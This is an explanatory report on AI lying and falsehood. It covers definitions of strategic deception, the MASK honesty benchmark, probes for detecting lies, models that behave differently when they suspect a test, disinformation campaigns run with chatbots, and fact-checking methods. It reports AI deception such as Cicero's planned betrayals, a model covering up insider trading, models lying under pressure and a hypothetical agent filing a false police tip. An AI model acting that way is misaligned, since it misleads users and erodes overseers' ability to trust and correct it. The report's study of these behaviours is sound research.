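According to a standard definition in philosophy, a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and wants the hearer to believe. To apply this to a machine without settling whether it has a mind, Shi and colleagues ask for evidence of three things:

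1. **An objective.** The system pursues some goal.
2. **A representation.** The system represents, somewhere in its working, that misleading the recipient would advance the goal.
3. **Selection.** The system chooses the misleading output for that reason.

They call output that meets all three criteria "strategic deception", which includes omissions and true statements that mislead. A lie is the narrower case in which the output is a claim that the system treats as false. If the claim is in fact false, the lie is also a deliberate falsehood. Besides GPT-4's claim to have a vision impairment, their examples include Cicero, a program that plays the board game Diplomacy and planned its betrayals of other players in advance, and a model that traded on inside information and then covered it up.

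The microwave conversation shows why all three criteria are needed. Training had selected for answers that pleased customers, including false ones. But the selection could have happened entirely during training, just as evolution gives a harmless fly a wasp's stripes without the fly planning to frighten birds. To be lying, the chatbot would have to represent that this customer would be more satisfied if misled, and answer on that basis. The experiment found that an incentive produced a gap between beliefs and claims, but it did not test whether the chatbot represented the customer's beliefs.

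Shi and colleagues list four kinds of evidence that could show that a model has such a representation, or at least make this more likely. Researchers can change the incentive and see whether the falsehood disappears, read the model's written reasoning, compare its stated intentions with what it does next, or examine its internal states. Each kind of evidence is indirect, and the case for lying is strongest when several agree.

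This standard is stricter than the one we apply to people, whom we call liars without examining their brains. With people, a motive and a known falsehood are usually enough, because we can assume that they have goals and understand that others can hold false beliefs. With a language model, those assumptions are part of what is in dispute. The stricter standard also helps in choosing a remedy. Shi and colleagues argue that better training signals can correct a misleading habit, whereas a system that misleads on purpose calls for limits on its objectives and ways to detect when those objectives diverge from its users'.

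### Separating belief from accuracy

Many tests presented as measures of honesty actually measure knowledge. A model that knows more will make fewer false statements, even if it is just as prone to lying. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) is designed to measure honesty and knowledge separately, using about 1,500 human-written examples.

Each example concerns one statement with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). The test has three steps:

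1. The model gets a "pressure prompt", a realistic request that gives it a reason to state something false.
2. The researchers ask it about the same fact three times in neutral terms. For yes-or-no statements, they add two indirect questions. If the answers are inconsistent, they record that the model has no belief.
3. Another model works out which answer each reply commits to, and a program compares them.

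Accuracy is agreement between the belief and the facts, and honesty is agreement between the belief and the statement under pressure. For the poverty rate, the possible results are:

| Belief when asked neutrally | Statement under pressure | Accurate belief? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | Above 5% | Yes | Honest |
| Above 5% | Not above 5% | Yes | Lie |
| Not above 5% | Not above 5% | No | Honest mistake |
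| Not above 5% | Above 5% | No | Lie, although the statement is true |

In the last row, someone tries to mislead but accidentally tells the truth. That person has still been dishonest, but the claim is true, so a reviewer who checked only facts would be right to pass it.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Grok 2 lied in 63% of the examples, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Models trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87 across 27 models) but tended to be less honest (a correlation of −0.60). These models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates are a poor guide to current ones. The lasting result is that knowledge and honesty are separate, so models can make fewer false statements without lying less.

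The headline honesty score is 100% minus the share of lies, so evasive replies count towards it. None of the models whose results the paper breaks down was openly honest in more than 46% of cases, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet must have evaded the question or lacked a consistent belief in more than a quarter of them. The automatic scoring agreed with human labels in 86.4% of 150 checked examples. The test does not cover omissions.

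A larger difficulty is whose lie it is. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of pressure that MASK uses:

- a situation that gives the model a reason to misreport a well-known fact
- private information from the deployer, with encouragement to tell the user a false story
- a falsehood that the model has already told and may repeat
- a request that invites false statistics
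- a half-written text containing falsehoods, for the model to continue
- a direct request for disinformation

In several of these cases, a person supplies the aim. If a company's instructions encourage a chatbot to hide a product's fault and the chatbot complies, the company has chosen the falsehood, and the model is closer to an employee who goes along with it. MASK therefore shows that models will contradict their own beliefs when someone gives them a reason to, but not that they would do so for goals of their own. Ren and colleagues built the intent to mislead into the examples and did not test for it separately, although they report that models afterwards acknowledged having lied.

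### Lie detectors

If a model's internal states differ between true and false statements, a detector called a *probe* might be able to read those states directly. A probe is usually a simple formula that converts the numbers inside the model while it processes a text into a score. Researchers fit the formula to examples of honest and dishonest answers.

Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight earlier probes with role-play. They gave three models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, characters such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a conspiracy theorist. The models answered yes-or-no questions on which the character's opinion conflicts with the facts, both in character and as ordinary assistants, which produced 8,916 responses. The researchers kept only the questions that a model answered correctly as an ordinary assistant, which showed that it had the knowledge its character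 denied.

Each probe's score is its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen true answer above a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. On Llama 3.3 70B, most of the earlier probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94. But in this comparison every false answer came with instructions to play a character and no true answer did, so a probe could score well by detecting the instructions.

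To rule this out, the researchers placed both answers after the same instructions. Some probes hardly changed, but others collapsed:

| Probe | Different instructions | Same instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on paired true and false replies in the same setting | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Trained on simple true and false facts in a chat format | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Trained on the same facts under "be honest" and "be dishonest" instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 |
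| Reads the model's answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 |

Scores below 0.5 mean that the probe tended to rate false answers as more truthful than true ones. One reason seems to be that many probes had learned to detect obedience. In the examples used to build these probes, the honest answers were usually the obedient ones. In a separate test, the model had to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. All but one of the earlier probes tended to score a wrong answer in the right brackets, such as "[11]", above a correct answer in the wrong ones, such as "(13)". The exception was a probe that gave reversed scores elsewhere too.

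Von Klinski and colleagues then built a probe from examples in which obedience and truth conflict. It scored 0.98 with both kinds of instructions. This is encouraging, but they expect other misleading cues to remain. On one of the other models, the probe based on "Did you lie?" passed all their tests for known cues almost perfectly but scored only 0.17 in the role-play with the same instructions.

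Even with a perfect score, such a probe would not be a lie detector in the ordinary sense, because the study counts an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the default assistant would say, including when the model is playing a part. If a user asks the model to play a medieval physician and it blames disease on bad air, the answer is false but nobody has been deceived. Von Klinski and colleagues accept that such cases are not clear examples of deception, and chose the definition because a false answer can do the same harm whatever produced it. The probe can therefore provide evidence that a model had the correct information. To find out whether the model aimed to mislead, researchers would have to look for something else inside it, such as a representation of what the reader will believe.

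### When a model suspects a test

Tests for lying are harder to interpret if the model recognises them as tests, because it may then behave better than it would with real users.

If a model tells no lies in 1,000 independent test runs, its true rate of lying in such situations is probably below 0.3% (with 95% confidence). But if it suspected a test in 960 of those runs, only the other 40 show how it behaves without that suspicion, and no lies in 40 runs is compatible with a rate of up to about 7%.

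The calculation assumes the worst case, in which runs where the model suspects a test are no evidence of how it behaves in other runs. But a model may consider the possibility of a test without being convinced of it, and it may behave well for the same reasons in both situations. Still, Shi and colleagues cite a study in which leading models changed their behaviour when they recognised an evaluation. Ren and colleagues tried to limit the problem by avoiding stock names such as "ABC Company", which make an example look like an exercise.

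Written reasoning, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering, is also less reliable evidence than it looks. Shi and colleagues point out that it may not reflect how the model reached its answer, because training rewards explanations that sound plausible rather than accurate ones. If the written reasoning contains a plan to mislead, that is still good evidence that the model aimed to mislead, but the absence of a plan is much weaker evidence that it didn't.

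### A hard case: a false police tip

It can be hard to tell whether an AI system is lying. Suppose, for example, a company is testing how well an AI model carries out tasks on the web, and the model submits a false tip about an unsolved murder to a real police website.

No person wanted the police to receive the tip. That leaves at least three explanations, and each puts it in a different class:

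- **A lie.** The model was pursuing a task, represented that someone at the police would believe the tip, and sent it because that belief would help.
- **Indifference.** The form had boxes to fill in, and the model filled them with plausible text without regard to whether it was true.
- **A mistake about the situation.** The model took the website for part of a test, so that in its view there was nobody to mislead.

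The last explanation shows that suspecting a test may make a model behave better than it otherwise would, but may also make it careless with real people whom it mistakes for part of the test.

A lie seems less likely than indifference or a mistake, because a lie would require the model to have had something to gain from misleading the detective. A tip form is also a clear request for facts, so inventing text to complete it would closely fit Fisher's definition of mindless bullshitting. But the false tip alone isn't enough to tell which of the three occurred. The evidence that could distinguish them is in the record of the run: what the task was, what the model wrote about the website before submitting the form, and whether it behaves the same way when a false tip would gain it nothing. Until someone examines that record, "cause unknown" is the right label, as it is for other errors without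 evidence of aim.

Without knowing which of the three explanations is true, the police can discard the tip and the company can prevent further tips by cutting off the model's internet access. The explanation matters for the longer-term repair. A model that mistakes real websites for tests needs better information about where it is, one that fills in forms with invented facts needs training to stop and ask, and one that lies to finish a task has a problem that would also affect its other tasks. Who deserves blame for the tip is a separate question, because the company ran the model in all three cases.

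## Deliberate falsehood by people who use AI

Some people use AI to produce false text on purpose. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on people the company banned from using its model Claude, describes an operator in Bangladesh who used a program called "fake_news_3.py". The operator used it to request batches of 15 headlines, 3 invented stories and 15 descriptions for an image generator. The stories favoured the Awami League, a party that lost power in 2024, and were meant for livestreams aimed at rural supporters with limited literacy. The operator wrote, "No one knows the news is fake".

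Claude did what the operator asked, so there was no malfunction to repair. An error belongs to this class when someone uses a model to produce a falsehood that they want others to believe. A more accurate model makes fewer mistakes, but it may also write a more convincing lie for anyone who gets it to comply.

### Ordering, publishing and not caring

People can be involved in a falsehood to different degrees. Take the seller of the anxiety supplement, whose trials had mixed results:

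- **Ordering.** The seller knows about the trials and tells the chatbot to write that they were a success.
- **Knowingly publishing.** The seller asks for an honest description, notices that the chatbot has made up a successful trial, and publishes the text anyway.
- **Not caring.** The seller publishes whatever the chatbot writes, true or not.
- **Good faith.** The seller trusts the chatbot and publishes its mistake.

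A seller who asks an AI for a false claim, or publishes one knowing it is false, commits a deliberate falsehood, because in each case the seller chooses a claim that will mislead. A seller who doesn't care whether the claim is true is a bullshitter in Frankfurt's sense. If the seller publishes the claim in good faith, it is an unintentional error, though perhaps a careless one.

A person can also falsify how certain something is. In one of Anthropic's cases, linked to Russian state media, Claude marked some claims as unverified, and the operator told it to drop the warnings and present everything as confirmed. The operator may not have known whether the claims were true, but had no basis for calling them confirmed, so doing that was a deliberate falsehood even if the claims later turned out to be right.

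### Invented experts in the news

In June 2026, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, reported a case that is hard to classify. A site called News-USA Today, which has no connection with USA Today, had quoted five nonexistent EFF experts in two months. EFF tried to contact the site and got no answer. On 9 June the site quoted an EFF executive director who doesn't exist either. Techdirt, a technology blog, republished EFF's report with a headline about how the site "keeps hallucinating" EFF staff.

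That headline implies that a model made up the names, but EFF's text doesn't settle whether the site was "hallucinating or fabricating" them. The most likely explanation may be that someone generates articles in bulk and publishes them unread. The sixth invented expert fits this explanation well, since someone who had read EFF's complaint and wanted to keep deceiving people would have had good reason to stop naming EFF.

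Other publishers made the same kind of error by failing to check, but corrected it once they knew of it. In its *Editor's Note* (2026), the technology magazine Ars Technica retracted an article within days because an AI tool had fabricated quotations in it, and said it had reviewed its recent work for similar problems. The Chicago Sun-Times apologised in 2025 for an AI-generated summer reading list in which, as EFF recounts, 10 of the 15 recommendations were false.

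Invented authors are stronger evidence of intent to deceive than invented quotations. An inattentive editor can miss a quotation that a model made up, but a company can hardly maintain a set of fake contributors without anyone knowing. Press Gazette's *AI in journalism*, a running list of confirmed cases, quotes Justin Brown of Brown Brothers Media, who admitted that until May 2026 the company's publications used bylines "that did not identify real people", some with false credentials. The *Columbia Journalism Review* found a site that credits the television journalist Christiane Amanpour with dozens of articles a day, on subjects from soccer to Bitcoin prices. In both cases somebody probably meant to mislead readers about the author, but that doesn't show that anybody knew of false claims in the articles.

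### How much there is, and how far it gets

False content has become very cheap to produce. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) reports that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, now tracks more than 3,700 AI spam news sites, up from 277 in June 2023. Some of that rise may come from NewsGuard getting better at finding such sites. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to one French advertising agency, which used Claude to write and rewrite at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages.

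Readers are harder to get. The site in Plagiarism Today's headline, The Wire by Acutus, had almost no traffic. Model Republic's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* (April 2026) reported that the site came to light after a "reporter" nobody could trace emailed an advocacy group for comment. The article also reported links between the site and a firm at the centre of OpenAI's political spending.

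Developers often rate the reach of such campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 (a single community on one platform) to 6. The ratings below come from Anthropic and three OpenAI reports: *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). The rating in the last row is also OpenAI's, as given in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

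| Operation | Main use of AI | Rating | How it reached people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese accounts criticising US tariffs | Comments and cartoons | 1 | Fake accounts on X |
| French agency's news sites | Articles | 2 | Its own sites and fake accounts |
| Russian promotion of the "International Burke Institute" | Social media posts | Low 3 | Social media and Telegram channels |
| Russian-run radio content in the Central African Republic | Scripts, posts and staff contracts | 4 | Daily broadcasts and local news outlets |
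| Articles by "Dr Manuel Godsin" | Commentary | Low 4 | Established African news sites |
| Russian front group in Latin America | Reports to superiors | 5 | A staged event, news coverage and a politician's response |

The operations rated 4 or 5 all got into established media, though this is partly true by definition, because a rating of 4 means that a campaign has broken out into mainstream media. OpenAI's February report has a more direct comparison. An operator generated seven tweets with one prompt, and investigators found six of them on different X accounts. The most popular had over 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least popular had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. Six tweets are a small sample, but since they all came from one prompt, the accounts probably explain most of the difference. OpenAI's investigator Nimmo had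 told Michigan Public (2024) that AI does not solve the main problem of such campaigns, which is distribution.

The highest-rated case is weak evidence for the power of AI-written propaganda. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the Russian operatives said they had posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding activities about Ukraine. The activities featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles. A Polish news report about one of the activities led a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest an entry ban on Bandera's supporters. The case received its rating because of that public response. Yet the operatives mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, in which they sometimes took credit for events they had not caused.

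An Iranian operation in the same story gives more support to the fears. Its operators used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and to pitch and polish their articles, and outlets published almost 100 of the articles. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had made the text authentic enough for legitimate outlets, and that such an operation would have struggled much more a few years ago. One of the fake journalists, though, posted in a section of the US site Daily Kos where anyone can publish without review.

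Fraud can do harm without reaching a large audience. OpenAI's February report describes a fake dating agency in which an AI chatbot played a flirtatious receptionist and passed Indonesian men on to people who took their money. OpenAI thinks the scam probably defrauded hundreds of people a month, though this estimate is based on what the scammers typed into ChatGPT.

The companies' reports can't show how common this is. Anthropic says it chose its most notable cases, each company sees only what people do with its own models, and a campaign that hides well may be more effective and less likely to appear in a report. The reports also count views, followers and published articles, which don't measure whether people changed their minds. They do show that publishing a lot of text doesn't by itself attract an audience, so the fear that sheer volume would sway the public looks exaggerated so far.

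### Pages planted for chatbots

Some false pages are meant more for chatbots than for human readers. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) describes a group of pro-Kremlin sites called the Pravda network, which published 3.6 million articles in 2024. NewsGuard, where Sadeghi and Blachez work, tested ten chatbots and found that they repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. The test used 15 false stories, according to *Russia 'Infected' Chatbots with Propaganda* (Shumlianskyi, 2025).

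When a chatbot repeats a false claim that someone deliberately planted on a web page, the page counts as a deliberate falsehood but the chatbot's answer counts as an unintentional error, because the model was only following a bad source and its deployer did not want the result.

A later audit, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found much lower rates. In April 2025, researchers put 13 questions about Kremlin-linked claims to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. They asked from two cities, using four separate instances of each chatbot in each city, and collected 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported the false claim. A Pravda site was cited in 34 answers (8%), but only four of those used it to support the claim.

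The citations depended heavily on the question:

| Questions about | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|
| Broad claims that the media had widely debunked (3 questions) | 96 | 0 |
| Specific claims taken from NewsGuard's test (5 questions) | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Details found only in Pravda stories (5 questions) | 160 | 20 (12.5%) |

The researchers conclude that the main cause is "data voids", subjects with little reliable material, rather than "grooming", the deliberate feeding of falsehoods to models. They also criticise NewsGuard for choosing obscure questions, not publishing all of them, and grouping answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation.

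Neither 33% nor 5% is a good estimate of what ordinary users see, because both tests used claims already known to be Russian disinformation. The later audit took place on a single day, and its 416 answers came from repeating only 13 questions. Both tests used chatbots that are now old. When someone at the University of Technology Sydney informally retried some of NewsGuard's questions in November 2025, no Pravda sources came up, according to UTS (2025).

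The grooming and data-void explanations also seem to overlap. Planted false pages should have the most effect on subjects that nobody else covers, so grooming would work best in a data void. The audit accepts that people can create such voids, and Riddle, a site about Russian affairs, argues that the two sets of findings agree about obscure topics. The audit is better evidence against the broader fear that millions of pages could change what chatbots write about well-covered events.

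Planted claims can also reach chatbots indirectly. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found that the network's sites were cited in Wikipedia articles and in Community Notes, the corrections that users add to posts on X. A chatbot that avoids Pravda sites could still pick up their claims from an article or note whose writer cited those sites in good faith.

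### When the aim changes along the way

A claim can change class when it passes to another person or when the same person learns something new. Suppose the supplement seller publishes a hallucinated trial in good faith, and a customer then sends the real results. If the seller reads them and posts the advertisement again, the second post is a deliberate falsehood, even though the wording is the same. Leaving the old advertisement up is less clear, because the seller makes no new statement. But once the seller has had time to take it down, leaving it up is a choice to let new customers believe it, which seems close enough to publishing it again.

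*OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that a Russian front group in Latin America recruited local researchers who apparently did honest work for it without knowing who was behind it. Accusing these researchers of disinformation would have been a mistake about their intent, even if the group itself meant to deceive.

Satire and fiction are false on purpose, but they aren't deliberate falsehoods in the sense used here because their writers expect readers to know they are false. Google's AI Overview made an unintentional error with the April Fool's story about bees, but a person who knew the story was a joke and used the summary to convince investors would be spreading disinformation. A novelist and a propagandist might both ask a chatbot for a realistic news report about an imaginary riot, so the request alone doesn't show which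 of them wrote it.

### Why checking the facts is not enough

A fact-check doesn't establish intent, and material that is part of a deception can pass one. OpenAI examined 36 articles on the Burke Institute's website and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere, many from real academic work, sometimes under the wrong author's name. Fortune (2026) contacted one listed author who had not known that the site was using her name, and found others who had died before the institute was founded. The institute maintains that it is a legitimate think tank. A reviewer who checked only the content of a copied article could easily have found nothing wrong.

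In another operation, OpenAI found that accounts run from China posed as Americans and complained that data centres were raising electricity bills, with links to genuine news stories. OpenAI depends on data centres and has an obvious interest in this debate, but its finding is about who ran the accounts and doesn't depend on whether bills went up. The staged school event in Peru is even harder to fact-check. A local outlet reported that one such event took place, so an accurate article about it would pass, although the organisers had acted on a fake request.

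A byline can be checked like any other claim. The articles by "Dr Manuel Godsin" credited him with a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI searched Norway's national research database and the university's library and found no trace of him, and his photograph matched the profile of a law student in St Petersburg. A reviewer could run these searches without judging the politics of the 53 articles under his name. The method works less well for anonymous comments, which may include no information about their author. Labelling a text as AI-written would not show whether it was deceptive, since honest people use AI too.

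### What can show intent

Outsiders rarely see a person's instructions to the model, so they have to rely on less direct signs, each of which can have an innocent explanation:

| Sign | Example | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination | The French agency's sites published near-identical articles on Congo and Rwanda within three minutes | Newspapers often print the same news agency's text |
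| Repetition after correction | News-USA Today quoted a sixth invented expert after EFF tried to contact it | Nobody read the message |
| Payment | The agency's sites seemed to change political sides depending on the customer | Clients also pay for honest advertising |
| Concealed authorship | Operators told ChatGPT to hide any sign that they were Russian | Dissidents use false names to stay safe |

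A sign is informative only if it is more common among people who mean to deceive than among people who don't. In terms of odds,

odds of intent after seeing the sign = odds before × P(sign | intent) / P(sign | no intent)

Suppose that one in five sites with false stories publishes them deliberately (odds of 1 to 4). If 60% of those sites share identical articles, but so do 30% of the others, finding identical articles raises the odds only to 1 to 2, a probability of 33%. If 60% of the deliberate sites invent their staff, but only 3% of the others do, finding invented staff raises the odds to 5 to 1, or 83%. These numbers are made up, but they illustrate why invented staff are better evidence than identical articles. Multiplying the effects of several signs would overstate the probability that the falsehood is deliberate if the signs have a common cause, such as one publishing system behind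 all the sites.

Repetition is the most convincing evidence of deliberate falsehood when the publisher clearly knew about the correction. OpenAI exposed a Russian campaign in October 2024 and reported in *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) that it was active again, apparently run by a marketing company. A campaign that resumes after public exposure is unlikely to be an honest mistake.

Each sign also supports a particular accusation. Hidden authorship shows that someone wanted to conceal who was speaking. Payment may show only that the customer had an aim and the writers didn't care. The French agency rewrote the same stories in opposite political directions for different audiences, which suggests that it had no view of its own to promote, and Anthropic could not confirm who the agency's customers were. Showing that someone knew a claim was false requires evidence about that claim, such as their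 reply to a correction or a message like the Bangladeshi operator's. Without such evidence, a reviewer can report that a site made up its authors but should not say that it lied about the news.

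## Which check finds which kind of error

Evidence of intent matters only after someone has found a false or misleading claim, which requires other checks. A reviewer can compare the text with its source, search for outside evidence, look up the citations or ask the model again. Each check catches only some errors, so a text can pass one check and still mislead its readers.

### Settling the meaning and splitting the text

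A long answer has to be broken into a list of claims before anyone can check it. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) presents Claimify, a Microsoft Research system that does this with a language model. It removes advice, speculation and other content that can't be verified. It then looks for sentences with more than one possible meaning and decides whether the question and the nearby sentences show which one is intended. Finally, it splits what remains into claims that make sense on their own.

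One of their examples is "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B." This could mean that AI advanced both fields at each company, or one field at each. If the nearby text explains that Company A builds solar panels and Company B reduces farms' water use, most readers would conclude that AI advanced one field at each. If it only calls both companies "environmental pioneers", readers can't tell which meaning is intended, and Claimify drops the whole sentence. It does this even when part of a sentence is clear.

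A sentence that a program drops as unclear has not passed the check, so a reviewer should ask for a clearer version or delete it. A program that drops such sentences without reporting them scores only the clear part of the text.

Metropolitansky and Larson tested Claimify, a method for extracting claims from text, on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot, using GPT-4o to run it. The answers supported 99% of the claims Claimify extracted, and between 89.1% and 99.2% of those extracted by three other methods. Checking an unsupported claim wastes effort because the answer never made it. Claimify captured 87.6% of the verifiable details in the answers, so about one in eight would go unchecked. VeriScore, the method with the 99.2% support rate, captured only 56.1%.

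Splitting can also change whether a claim is true. Suppose an answer reports that John Smith argued for government regulation on a podcast about electric vehicles. The extracted claim "John Smith supports government regulations" looks complete, but a checker might find that he opposes regulating AI and reject it. Metropolitansky and Larson tested for this by restoring the missing context and checking each claim again. When the evidence came from Google Search, the verdict changed for 11.5% of Claimify's claims. For another 7.9%, the verdict stayed the same but the evidence for the short claim did not support the full one.

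### Comparing each claim with the source

If the model worked from a document, a reviewer can compare each claim with that document. This check finds contradictions and additions, such as the wrong closing date in the library summary. It misses any mistake the model copied from the document.

Recent models still make many errors that this check can find. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites an October 2026 ranking by Vectara, a company that measures how often models' summaries contain unsupported material. The newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had hallucination rates between 6.5% and 19.2%. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, had a lower rate, 5.6%.

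Hobbs and Hinson tested automated checking on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 29,320 claims that people have labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. The usual score is

balanced accuracy = (share of supported claims accepted + share of unsupported claims caught) / 2

GauntletScore puts each claim to two or three AI models and counts evidence against a claim only when two of them agree. It scored 79.5%, nearly the same as the best published system, while a program that accepts every claim scores 50%. Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells GauntletScore, but they released its verdict on every claim so that others can recalculate the score.

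Two checkers with similar overall scores can make different kinds of mistakes. GauntletScore accepted 81.9% of the supported claims and caught 77.2% of the unsupported ones. One of its component models, working alone, accepted 89.1% and caught 66.6%, so it would raise fewer false alarms but miss a third of the errors.

Even GauntletScore's rates would leave a reviewer with a lot of work. Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims are unsupported. The program would flag about 39 of them and miss about 11, but it would also flag about 172 of the 950 supported claims, so fewer than one flag in five would be correct. If the program also relied on a splitter that captures 87.6% of the details, together they would catch only about 68% of the unsupported material (0.876 × 0.772), assuming their failures are independent.

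When GauntletScore's two cheaper models both confidently found a claim supported, they were right 98.7% of the time. A reviewer short of time could leave those claims until last, although they made up only a fifth of the total. Summaries of full-length news articles were much harder to check. GauntletScore caught 33 of their 57 unsupported claims, and the single model caught 21. Many of the errors were a single wrong detail in an otherwise accurate summary, which is easy to miss when judging the summary as a whole.

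### Searching for outside evidence

A reviewer needs outside evidence if there is no source, or if the source itself may be wrong. FActScore, an automated method from 2023, split AI-written biographies into claims and compared them with Wikipedia. SAFE, from 2024, used Google instead. When Metropolitansky and Larson ran it, a model wrote a search query, read the results and refined the query, making five queries in total with three results each. Newer systems also weigh sources by quality. GauntletScore normally does this, but its makers switched the weighting off for the benchmark.

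Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, measured how much accuracy depends on the evidence a model receives. They took 1,913 claims from AI answers to questions about misleading stories on Japanese social media. One answer, for example, wrongly claimed that calling an ambulance in Japan normally costs money. Three professional annotators checked every claim against web pages from a list of approved sites. The researchers then had six models label the claims as supported, refuted or impossible to settle. The scores below are averages of the F1 scores for the three labels, where 1 is perfect:

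| What the model received besides the claim | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Llama-3.1-Swallow, a small open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| The passage that the annotators relied on | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| A long extract from the page with that passage | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Short extracts from up to ten pages | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.46 |

Asking a chatbot whether a claim is true, without letting it search, is therefore a weak check. The small model nearly matched the large ones when it was given the right passage, but it lost most of that benefit when it had to choose between pages. All the models could do worse with a real search, because the extracts in this experiment always included the annotators' passage if there was one.

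All six models were less accurate on claims that directly answered the user's question, which matter most to a reviewer, than on side details. Claude Sonnet 5 was 67% accurate on the direct answers and 77% accurate on the side details.

Even the annotators, at a cost of about $7.50 per claim, could not settle 29% of the claims. Failing to find evidence for a claim does not show that it is false. For example, there may be nothing published about the returns box at a town library, whether or not the box exists.

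Search also fails when the available pages are bad, as when the Pravda network planted false stories on subjects nobody else covered. Niwa and colleagues reduced this risk by accepting only sites that an outside institution had vetted, such as government bodies and members of the Japanese newspaper association. Hobbs and Hinson deal with a related problem by counting evidence with a common origin only once, so ten websites that reprint one news agency's story count as one piece of evidence.

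### Looking up the citations

To check a citation, a reviewer should confirm that the source exists and then that it supports the claim. Searching a library catalogue or following the link exposes most invented references. Reading the cited passage takes longer, but it is needed to catch real sources that the text misrepresents.

*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) divides citation checking into three questions: whether the link opens, whether the page is about the right subject, and whether it supports the claim. In its worked example, an answer describes a Taylor series (a way of writing a function as a sum) as having finitely many terms. The answer cites a calculus textbook page that covers Taylor series but defines them as infinite sums, so the citation passes the subject check but fails the support check.

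AI judges sometimes confuse those two questions. Six models labelled the citations in the study, and 263 of their 378 split decisions were about whether a source was relevant, while none were about whether the link worked. The models disagreed most often when a source was on the right subject but contradicted the claim.

Hobbs and Hinson describe an AI-drafted message from their own company that credited a lawyer with a court decision he had written about but never argued. Both the lawyer and the decision were real, so looking them up would not have revealed the error, and the message went out.

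A source can also exist, support the claim and still be unreliable because its publisher has retracted it. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, researchers asked ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. Its answers cited retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in only three. The model is old, but reviewers should still look for a retraction notice as well as the paper.

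### What AI judges get wrong

Language models now do much of this comparing, searching and looking up, but some are too literal. *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026) used two models to judge claims about statistical tables. Llama 3.3 marked claims as false if they contained any rounded number, until the researchers instructed it to allow rounding. Most of the claims that the other model, Qwen3, marked as false also differed from the table only by rounding. On claims from Wikipedia, GauntletScore often rejected fair paraphrases and accepted only 71% of the supported claims.

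Other judges accept too many claims. When Niwa and colleagues gave the model LLM-jp-4 a claim and the passage needed to check it, it labelled 54% of claims as supported. That rose to 93% when they also included the user's question and the full AI answer, although the instructions were to judge only the claim. All four small open models showed the same tendency, apparently because they treated the surrounding answer as evidence for its own claims. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 lost much less accuracy with the added text.

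*Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) added increasing numbers of factual errors to answers and checked whether each method's score fell accordingly. The scores of general language models tracked the errors less closely than those of methods built on an entailment model, which only determines whether one text follows from another. A language model's fluent explanation is therefore a poor reason to choose it as a judge over a simpler program.

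Judges may also give higher ratings to text from their own family of models, so the researchers who tested Qwen3 added a judge from a different developer. A second judge also helps with chance errors, but requiring two judges to agree can let more unsupported claims through. On a sample of 2,992 claims, GauntletScore wrongly rejected fewer supported claims than its strictest component model did alone, but it also caught fewer unsupported ones.

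### Asking again and measuring disagreement

A model that is guessing will often guess differently the next time. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this into a measure that needs no source. It works as follows:

1. Ask the same question several times.
2. Put answers with the same meaning into one group, so that "In 1962" and "It opened in 1962" count as the same.
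3. Calculate the entropy, H, from the share p of the answers in each group:

H = −Σ p ln p

Suppose someone asks a chatbot ten times when the library opened. Seven answers give 1962, two give 1926 and one gives 1958. Then

H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80

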